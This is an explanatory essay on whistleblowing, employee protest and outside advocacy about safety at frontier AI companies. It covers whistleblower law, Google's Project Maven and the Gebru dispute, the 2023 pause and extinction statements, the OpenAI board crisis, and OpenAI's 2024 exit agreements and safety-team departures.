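# Whistleblowing and Outside Advocacy on Safety at Frontier AI Companies

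## What whistleblowing means and why AI companies are a hard case

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, by a current or former worker, to a person or body that may be able to act on it. The practice is recent at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models. Since 2018, employees of OpenAI, Google and other technology firms have taken objections to managers, regulators, courts, reporters and the public. Some objected to a particular customer or product. Others believed their employers were taking dangerous risks with the technology itself. Advocacy groups, which campaign from outside the companies to change AI policy or company conduct, have taken up many of these concerns, and legislators have begun to write protections for the people who raise them. Critics say the campaigns give the public a distorted picture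 of AI.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

Researchers most often use a definition of whistleblowing from two management scholars, Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They defined it as the disclosure by former or current members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to act on it. The words "immoral or illegitimate" matter for AI because they cover conduct that no statute forbids. Near and Miceli considered an act illegitimate if it fell outside the authority that members and society grant the organisation. An employee who dislikes a legitimate decision and suggests a better one is dissenting, but not whistleblowing. They acknowledged that this boundary is unclear, because the whistleblower judges what is illegitimate and the people in charge may sincerely disagree.

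A whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice. A chief executive who cancels a dangerous release is therefore not a whistleblower, but a safety researcher who can only ask for the cancellation can be one, even if finding problems is her job. Near and Miceli counted people in such roles as whistleblowers, and cited a Defense Department auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts.

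Earlier writers disagreed about who must receive a complaint for it to count as whistleblowing, and some held that only complaints to outsiders qualify. Near and Miceli counted internal complaints too, partly because any report shows that somebody knows about the practice and wants it stopped, and partly because nobody had yet compared the two kinds. Distinguishing three routes is still useful because laws treat them differently. Internal disclosure goes to someone inside the company, external disclosure to an authority outside it, and public disclosure to the press or the public. One person may use several. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) describes Susan Ray, who reported a fellow nurse's treatment of disturbed patients inside a Canadian hospital and, when that failed, went to the nursing regulator in Ontario. AI engineers have no comparable professional regulator.

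Several other acts overlap with whistleblowing. One is leaking, the unauthorised release of confidential information. An engineer who gives a reporter evidence of a concealed accident is both leaking and whistleblowing, but leaking a launch date is not whistleblowing because it exposes no wrongdoing. Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, did both in 2018 when he described how the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts him among the few technology whistleblowers who risked liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids sharing a company's confidential information.

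A public resignation statement is whistleblowing if it reveals a practice. If it only expresses alarm about where the industry is heading, it is closer to protest, as is signing an open letter. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* sets Near and Miceli's definition beside a narrower one, which requires the release of non-public information outside normal channels and would exclude most open letters. De Maria calls such letters "public protesting". Campaigning from outside is not whistleblowing under any of these definitions, because the campaigner was never a member of the organization, though a campaign may well spread a whistleblower's information further than the whistleblower could. Whistleblower laws protect disclosures, so a person who resigns with a general warning may get no protection from them.

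### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for what unhappy members of an organisation can do. They can choose exit, which means leaving, or voice, which means speaking up to get the fault corrected. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and speak up. Near and Miceli classed whistleblowing as voice. A worried employee at an AI company might exit by moving quietly to a rival or a university. She might use voice by sending a memo to a manager, complaining to the board, calling a regulator or giving an interview. She might also stay and keep quiet, perhaps because she trusts the people in charge.

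Hirschman pointed out that exit weakens voice when the people who leave are a firm's most quality-conscious customers or an organisation's most valuable members. If the researchers who care most about safety resign, fewer people remain to object at the next release. Researchers who resign and publicly criticise the company are trying to combine exit with voice. Hirschman thought that the dropouts of the 1960s came closer to voice than earlier Americans who simply moved on, because they left so conspicuously.

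He also argued that people who have given up a lot to enter a country will put off admitting doubts about it, and may speak with unusual force once they can no longer suppress them. He was writing about immigrants to the United States, so applying this to a research laboratory is a stretch, but it seems at least plausible for someone who gave up an academic career to join a company with a safety mission.

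Near and Miceli broke whistleblowing into a series of decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrongful and whether to report it; the organisation then decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the reporter. They drew on a 1981 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals. The board sent questionnaires to 12,000 randomly selected staff in 15 departments and agencies, and 65% responded. About 80% of respondents put the belief that a report would achieve something among their two most important motives for reporting. About 40% chose protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for the disclosure. Civil servants stated these motives more than forty years ago, so the numbers may not carry over to AI companies today. If the ordering does, a law that only forbids retaliation will produce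 few reports unless whoever receives them has the power and knowledge to act on them.

### Reporting a violation and reporting a danger

In an invented case set in 2024, an engineer at a San Francisco AI company is testing a model due for release in two weeks. In a handful of runs, the model gives a novice usable help towards a biological weapon. The company's published safety policy calls for another round of tests after such a result, but her managers judge the runs to be noise and skip the round. The engineer puts the chance of a disaster at perhaps one in a hundred. She looks for a law that the release would break and cannot find one.

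Whether the law shields her depends on how it defines a protected disclosure, which is a report that an employer may not punish someone for making. Violation-based protection covers an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of law, while danger-based protection covers one who reports what she reasonably believes is a serious danger, whether or not it is legal. The engineer needs danger-based protection, but before 2025 the American rules were a patchwork, and most of them offered only violation-based protection.

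The main exception applied to government employees. Congress began protecting federal employees who disclosed dangers in the civil service law of 1978, and strengthened the protection in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2302, a federal agency may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She can be wrong, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Even a disclosure to a newspaper can qualify if no statute or secrecy order forbids it. The law excludes the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and it does not protect mere disagreement with a lawful policy decision.

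Courts have had to work out what "substantial and specific" means. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after speaking to the *Washington Post* about the effects of thin staffing. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, found that the Merit Systems Protection Board had used the wrong standard and sent the case back. Gilbert Employment Law's *MSPB Upholds Former Park Police Chief's Removal* lists the three factors the court named: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how bad the consequences would be. In a later ruling, according to Gilbert Employment Law's *Court Backs Prominent Whistleblower*, the judges protected her disclosures about rising traffic accidents on a parkway but not those about budget deliberations.

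The engineer is a private employee, so none of this helps her directly. But she would face the same factors under any law that protected warnings of danger and borrowed the federal wording. Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened. The engineer is warning of an enormous harm with a small probability and no date, and a judge could weigh those three factors either way.

Securities law protects whistleblowers in the private sector, but only when they report securities violations such as shareholder fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added protection for people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in large cases it awards them 10 to 30% of what the government collects. In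 2024 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. The engineer might have been protected if her company had assured investors that it always completed its safety tests and she had reported that assurance as false. The model's danger would then have been only background to her complaint.

That leaves state law, which for most frontier AI staff means California's. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for them. The statute, which the legal information site FindLaw reproduces, forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is disclosing a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She may disclose it to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague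 with the power to investigate, but the statute does not list reporters. An employer that retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, on top of other remedies. The section also does not apply to employers' rules that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who break them. This is a problem for AI staff because almost everything about an unreleased model may be a trade secret. California also protects complaints about unsafe working conditions, as CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act* notice explains, but those concern the safety of employees, while the engineer is worried about the public.

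The answer would be different if she worked in Manhattan. New York's section 740 (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects an employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes either breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and independent contractors. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip that step if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. The engineer has told her managers and they have decided to go ahead, so she could probably take her evidence to an agency or a legislator. The press is still not on the statute's list of recipients.

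New York's legislature added the "or" in an amendment that took effect in January 2022, making a violation of law and a public danger separate grounds for protection. The earlier wording, preserved in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required a violation that itself created a public danger. In *Remba v. Federation Employment & Guidance Service* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals therefore rejected the claim of a woman who said she had lost her job for objecting to fraudulent billing of New York City, because the fraud endangered nobody's health. The engineer's claim would have failed for the opposite reason, since there was a danger but no violation. Few other states have taken New York's approach, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies.

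There is a reasonable case for the narrower standard, because employers and courts can look up a law. Under a danger standard, judges would have to assess contested forecasts, and the law might protect every engineer who loses an argument about a release date. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to filter out such claims, but how well they would do so for AI was untested before 2025. Some have considered a middle ground, which is to protect reports that a company broke its own safety policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, noted that releasing a model in breach of the developer's safety policy may be clearly risky without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports. LawAI's comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint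 California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), advised against a general recommendation to protect reports of policy breaches and pointed to state bills that used danger as the test instead. The danger test seems better, because protection tied to company policy would give the most cover to staff at companies with the strictest policies and none to staff at companies with no written policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopted a danger-based test for some employees.

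### What sets frontier AI apart

Near and Miceli opened their paper with an employee who tells the press about flaws in a nuclear power plant. A nuclear regulator can send someone to inspect the plant, but before 2025 no American agency had a comparable right to inspect an AI model before its release. Outsiders cannot test a system that exists only on a company's own servers, and companies publish too little to make up for this. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of 14 major developers, which scored them for openness at an average of 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on their models' effects in the world. Katyal, writing about discriminatory algorithms, had already argued that trade secrecy keeps such systems from scrutiny and that whistleblowing is one of the few ways around it.

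AIWI makes the same case, writing that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This is decent evidence that insiders notice what formal checks miss, but weaker evidence about AI risk. The engineer is reporting a forecast, while fraud has usually happened by the time someone reports it and leaves records that an investigator can check.

Forecasts create a problem that no legal wording can remove. Suppose her estimate of one in a hundred is exactly right. In 99 cases out of 100, the company releases the model, nothing terrible happens, and she looks like an alarmist, while her managers look prudent even if they were reckless. Experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are, so she cannot appeal to a settled figure, and an observer can learn almost nothing about who was right from one uneventful release.

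Employees at frontier AI companies also have financial reasons to stay silent. These companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar rights, and while a company is private, employees can usually sell them only when it arranges or permits a sale. A successful warning may also reduce the value of their equity. In 2024 it emerged that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff who refused to promise silence could lose even vested equity, which they had already earned. A civil penalty of $10,000 does little to deter an employer when so much money is at stake.

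Near and Miceli expected people to report more readily when they have another job to go to. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the others may be wary of a specialist known for going to regulators. Moving to one of them may not ease her conscience much either, if it is building the same kind of system under the same competitive pressure. Near and Miceli also expected an organisation to be more likely to punish a whistleblower when it does not depend on her. A researcher whom rivals would hire tomorrow can therefore speak more freely than most employees in most industries, but a junior tester or contractor at the same company may see the same evidence and have none of that leverage.

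## Employee protest and the first public campaigns, 2018 to 2023

The first large employee protest over AI was against a Google contract with the US Defense Department. The contract, signed in September 2017, let the department use Google's AI tools to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. In spring 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (IT-Online, 2018). The signers wanted Pichai to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April 2018, and Software Ethics Casebook, an online collection of cases, puts the total at nearly 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned in May.

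On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She reportedly cited the backlash. Fox Business' *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash*, which relays Gizmodo's account of the meeting, adds that she said Google had signed when it was more focused on military work. On 7 June Google published a set of AI principles. Casilli, an academic who had signed a letter supporting the employees, observed in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* (2018) that the principles ruled out AI weapons but left Google free to work with the military.

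The staff got the contract dropped, though only when it expired, and won part of the policy they wanted. That is a lot for a petition with no legal force, especially as Greene had been pushing hard to sell cloud services to the government. The petition was more protest than whistleblowing, since the signers exposed no hidden danger.

They could organise only because they knew what Google was building. In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported their argument that secrecy would keep workers from learning how the military used the technology. If the employees are right, classified work weakens protest as well as whistleblowing.

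### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, Gebru's managers told her to withdraw "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper she had written with Mitchell and others. The paper described the risks of large language models, the kind of system that now powers chatbots, including their environmental impact and the biases they pick up from their training text. Gebru's employment at Google ended within weeks.

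Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails that give both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had warned the public relations and policy staff before she began writing. They gave her no feedback for two months. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply and got back another order to retract.

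Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. He said they had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers, who then found that it ignored work on more efficient models and on reducing bias.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Gebru could have given early notice of the project and still handed over the finished paper late, and Dean acknowledged that somebody had approved it for submission. The main disagreement was over whether anonymous reviewers could order a retraction that the authors had no chance to contest.

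Google and Gebru also disagreed about how her job ended. Dean wrote that she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he had consulted, and had said she would otherwise agree on a leaving date. Google accepted this as a resignation. Gebru denied resigning. In a post quoted by Information Age, she said that she "had asked for simple conditions first" and would respond after her holiday. Google cut off her account immediately and reportedly faulted an email in which she had told colleagues that their diversity work was futile. This looks more like a dismissal than a resignation, whatever she had written about leaving.

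More than 1,400 Google employees had signed a protest letter by 4 December, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), and the number later reached about 2,700. They wanted Google to explain why it had rejected the paper and to set clear rules for reviewing research, TechTarget reported. Pichai sent staff an apology, but Google did not take Gebru back. Critics quoted by The Next Web (2020) mocked him for writing that she had "left Google unhappily".

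Mitchell criticised Google publicly. She also used software to search her corporate email for examples of discrimination against Gebru, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021). Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her five weeks later, on 19 February. The company told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and accused her of "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell described her dismissal as punishment, writing in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) that the firing of Gebru had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". The Alphabet Workers Union's *AWU statement on retaliation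 against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), issued when Google suspended her access, had already called the treatment of the two women an attack on people trying to make Google's technology more ethical.

Both versions of Mitchell's case may be true. An employee who suspects retaliation needs documents to prove it, but collecting them can break confidentiality rules and give the employer a lawful-sounding reason to dismiss her. Anyone who wants to show a regulator that a company skipped a safety test has the same problem.

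On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit but did not release the findings. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure, and the company promised to grade executives on diversity. It had also just appointed Marian Croak to lead its AI ethics teams. Samy Bengio, a senior AI scientist, later left Google and joined Apple.

The protest over Gebru drew nearly as many employees as the one over Maven but achieved much less. This may be because Maven's opponents asked Google to give up one customer, while Gebru's supporters wanted a say in how it handled research critical of a technology central to its business. Two cases at one company are weak evidence, however. Gebru's offer to leave also gave her managers an easy way to get rid of her. A threat of exit, in Hirschman's sense, works only on an employer who would rather keep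 the person making it. By then she was pessimistic about internal persuasion, and her email advised colleagues to stop writing documents and think about what pressure they could apply from outside.

### Extreme risk becomes a public cause

Outside pressure grew quickly in 2023, although much of it concerned a different danger. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and rivals were hurrying out competing products. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4. The institute said that the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.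 Under the proposal, developers would spend the time writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and other AI research could continue.

The letter's signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The Decoder also noted three insiders among them, researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind. More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, and the count eventually passed 31,000. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper as evidence of AI's risks. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had raised concerns about it. Some critics charged that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

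No pause took place. The letter called for a pause that included every key actor, which made one unlikely because each company could wait for the others. A developer whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 also had little to lose by signing, since it could use the six months to catch up. Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, in the same year (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Signing required little sacrifice, though this doesn't show that the signers were insincere.

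Geoffrey Hinton gave up more by leaving Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. He was 75, and his work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI. When news of his departure broke on 1 May, the *New York Times* story implied that he wanted to criticise Google, which he denied. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and WHDH quotes him adding that the company "has acted very responsibly". His departure was not whistleblowing, but it suggested that even a famous scientist with no complaint against his employer felt unable to speak freely while it paid him, and few employees could afford to leave as he did.

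Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Hinton and Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

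Unlike the pause letter, the statement made no specific demands, which probably helps explain why the chief executives of competing companies could all sign it. It also made catastrophe a more respectable worry for their employees, who could now point out that their own chief executives had warned of one. Those executives had not, however, promised to delay any models because of the risk.

The UN Secretary-General and Britain's prime minister repeated the warning, and the British government was putting £100 million into AI safety research, according to Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners who welcomed the politicians' response. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, had put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces the group's central demand, a temporary halt to training the most powerful general systems,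 to the March letter.

PauseAI held its first protest on 23 May 2023 outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and, in the group's view, was driving a dangerous race. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, particularly the European Union, to pause AI development and hold a summit on AI's risks. Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park that November, and PauseAI demonstrated outside it, but there is no sign that the Brussels protest led to the summit.

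ControlAI began in October 2023, shortly before the summit, as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. It preferred lobbying and advertising to demonstrations, and hired a blimp to fly over the event. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), the group's first policy paper, argued that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough. It proposed an international consortium to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power used to train it. ControlAI's immediate target was "responsible scaling policies", the rules companies set for themselves on what safety measures they must have in place before building more capable models. The group thought these policies gave developers permission to keep going.

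In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, Control AI takes credit for keeping any endorsement of these policies out of the summit's communiqué. The communiqué may well have omitted them, but many governments negotiated it, and the group's own account is weak evidence that its campaign caused the omission.

### OpenAI's staff and the board

Two weeks after the summit, OpenAI employees showed far more power than the Google protesters or the campaigners had. A non-profit board controlled the company and was supposed to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' returns. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On Monday employees signed a letter to the directors in which they called the board "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that it resign and bring back Altman and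 the company's president, Greg Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*).

About 500 people signed at first. By that night, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature was genuine, but nobody seriously doubted that most of the company had signed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him later left.

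This suggests that employees at a frontier developer can overrule the people legally in charge of it, at least when nearly all of them act together and have jobs available elsewhere. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". But the staff used this power to protect a chief executive from the board meant to supervise him, so the episode doesn't show whether they would use it to restrain one.

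Their motives are hard to judge because many of them had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and expected to finish as early as the following month. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the deal in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to sell now expected a lower price or no sale at all, according to the part of the story that The Loadstar reproduced. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the deal was back on after Altman's return.

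The signatures don't show whether employees wanted to protect their payouts or thought the board had endangered the mission. Some may have signed because their managers had, or because it was uncomfortable to be among the last holdouts. Investors also wanted Altman back, and a writer for Fortune (2023) understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter, though no second source appears to have confirmed this.

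Signing also did not mean that a person trusted Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had taken concerns about his management to the board, yet she was the first to sign, according to an article on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因"缺乏信任"被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and director who had told Altman he was fired, signed as well.

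In May 2026 Murati testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The staff letter could not have revealed this, because it dealt with who should run the company, not how its models were reviewed. The share sale also gave employees a reason to want Altman back in November 2023, so a fairer test of employees as a check on management would be a dispute in which the safer choice cost them money.

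## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

OpenAI's staff had acted together in November 2023, when a share sale was expected. People who left over the following months each had to choose between keeping the equity they had earned and staying free to criticise the company. The public learned of this on 17 May 2024, when Vox (2024) described the contract that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

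### What the exit papers required

OpenAI gave its staff units in a holding company, Aestas Management Company, instead of ordinary shares. The units vested gradually, and an employee would normally have thought of her vested units as hers. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned began with a routine letter about the last day of work, expenses and health insurance. In one sentence of that letter, OpenAI told the employee that the terms of her units required her to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep them.

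The employee's release of claims included the usual promise not to sue, and the claims she gave up expressly included whistleblowing and retaliation. She also promised, with no end date, not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its officers or its investors to anyone else in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. A true statement could break this promise, because the contract listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones. In return, she received only the equity she had already earned.

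Another paragraph made the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". The employee could discuss them with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parents and children, but with almost nobody else. She was liable if her father repeated them to a neighbour. Vox's reporter wrote that merely acknowledging the agreement would violate it, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a safety researcher who left OpenAI and kept quiet was satisfied with the company or under contract not to criticise it.

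Even if she signed, OpenAI could take back the units and recover its legal fees by later proving that she had broken the agreement. Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco rather than to a judge and jury.

The employee also had much less time than the letter's 60 days suggested, because the release became void unless she signed it within seven. A second Vox article, on 22 May, quoted OpenAI's replies to two people who had asked for more time to study the papers, one for another week and the other for two. A company representative told the person who wanted two weeks that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Most former employees gave in and signed.

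When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed. Because OpenAI was private, its staff could sell their units only in tender offers, the occasional sales that the company arranged or permitted. Without access to those, he would have had valuable units that he could not sell. Vox found that the holding company's founding documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell and let it reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

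### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to research AI governance and resigned two years later. He refused to sign the release, putting about $2 million of equity at risk, according to TIME. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI using public facts and his own judgement, and to tell people about the choice the company had given him. But the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied, so he could not publish internal test results or launch plans.

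OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, so he may not have lost any, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. If he had thought OpenAI had an even chance of carrying out its threat, the expected cost of refusing was about $1 million, and most of the benefit would go to other people. So colleagues who signed may have been just as worried about AI as he was.

The company backed down within a week of the first article. On 18 May Altman posted an apology. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He called the provision one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him as head of OpenAI, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

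Vox then published documents that made these apologies harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents on 10 April 2023, including the clauses that allowed it to cancel vested units. Kwon's signature was on the letter that told departing staff to sign the exit agreement or lose those units. Altman may have signed the long legal documents without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that his account was false. Kwon is less likely to have missed a plain sentence in a two-page letter.

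Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a 2025 court declaration, writing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was not a neutral witness, since he then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But he had been on OpenAI's staff, and he made the accusation under his own name in federal court.

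Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. The exception was people whose clause was "mutual", meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Departing staff usually negotiate such terms individually, so the exception may have covered some of the more senior or contentious departures.

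The company was vaguer about share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". This was not a promise, and the founding documents still allowed OpenAI to exclude people from sales.

Still, this was a quick and substantial concession. An angry workforce and a reporter with leaked documents got OpenAI to change a five-year-old practice in six days, whereas Google's staff had needed thousands of signatures to end one military contract. It probably helped that the threat affected every employee who held equity, including those with no interest in AI safety.

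### Leike and Aschenbrenner

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, explained his resignation on the day the first Vox article appeared. The team studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, set this beside Sutskever's farewell post from a few days earlier, in which he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

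Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered in a post co-signed with Altman and reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They pointed to the care taken in releasing GPT-4 and to the company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks, and wrote that it would be fine if safety work delayed future releases. In a separate post, Altman conceded that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". Neither man directly answered the charge that products had come before safety.

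Leike was well placed to know, but he described a general tendency and named no release or skipped test, so outsiders could check little beyond one promise. OpenAI had publicly committed 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and Senator Schatz's office (2024) asked in a letter whether the company still planned to do this. If Leike had already signed the standard exit agreement, his post would have put his equity at risk.

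Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the same team, and a second researcher in April 2024 for leaking. Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview in June, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* sets out step by step.

By his account, he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important research secrets. Colleagues and some managers mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later the company had a serious security incident, and he sent the memo to members of the board. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning. Months later OpenAI dismissed him for showing a planning document to three outside researchers. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that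 sharing such drafts was normal. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, though he said it had published a similar timetable itself. He also said that a company lawyer had asked him about his loyalty, and that OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason it dismissed him rather than just warning him.

OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. The denial appears in a New York Times investigation, which The Star published as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The investigation reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees that April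 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they saw no threat to national security: as far as they could tell, the hacker was acting alone and not for a foreign state.

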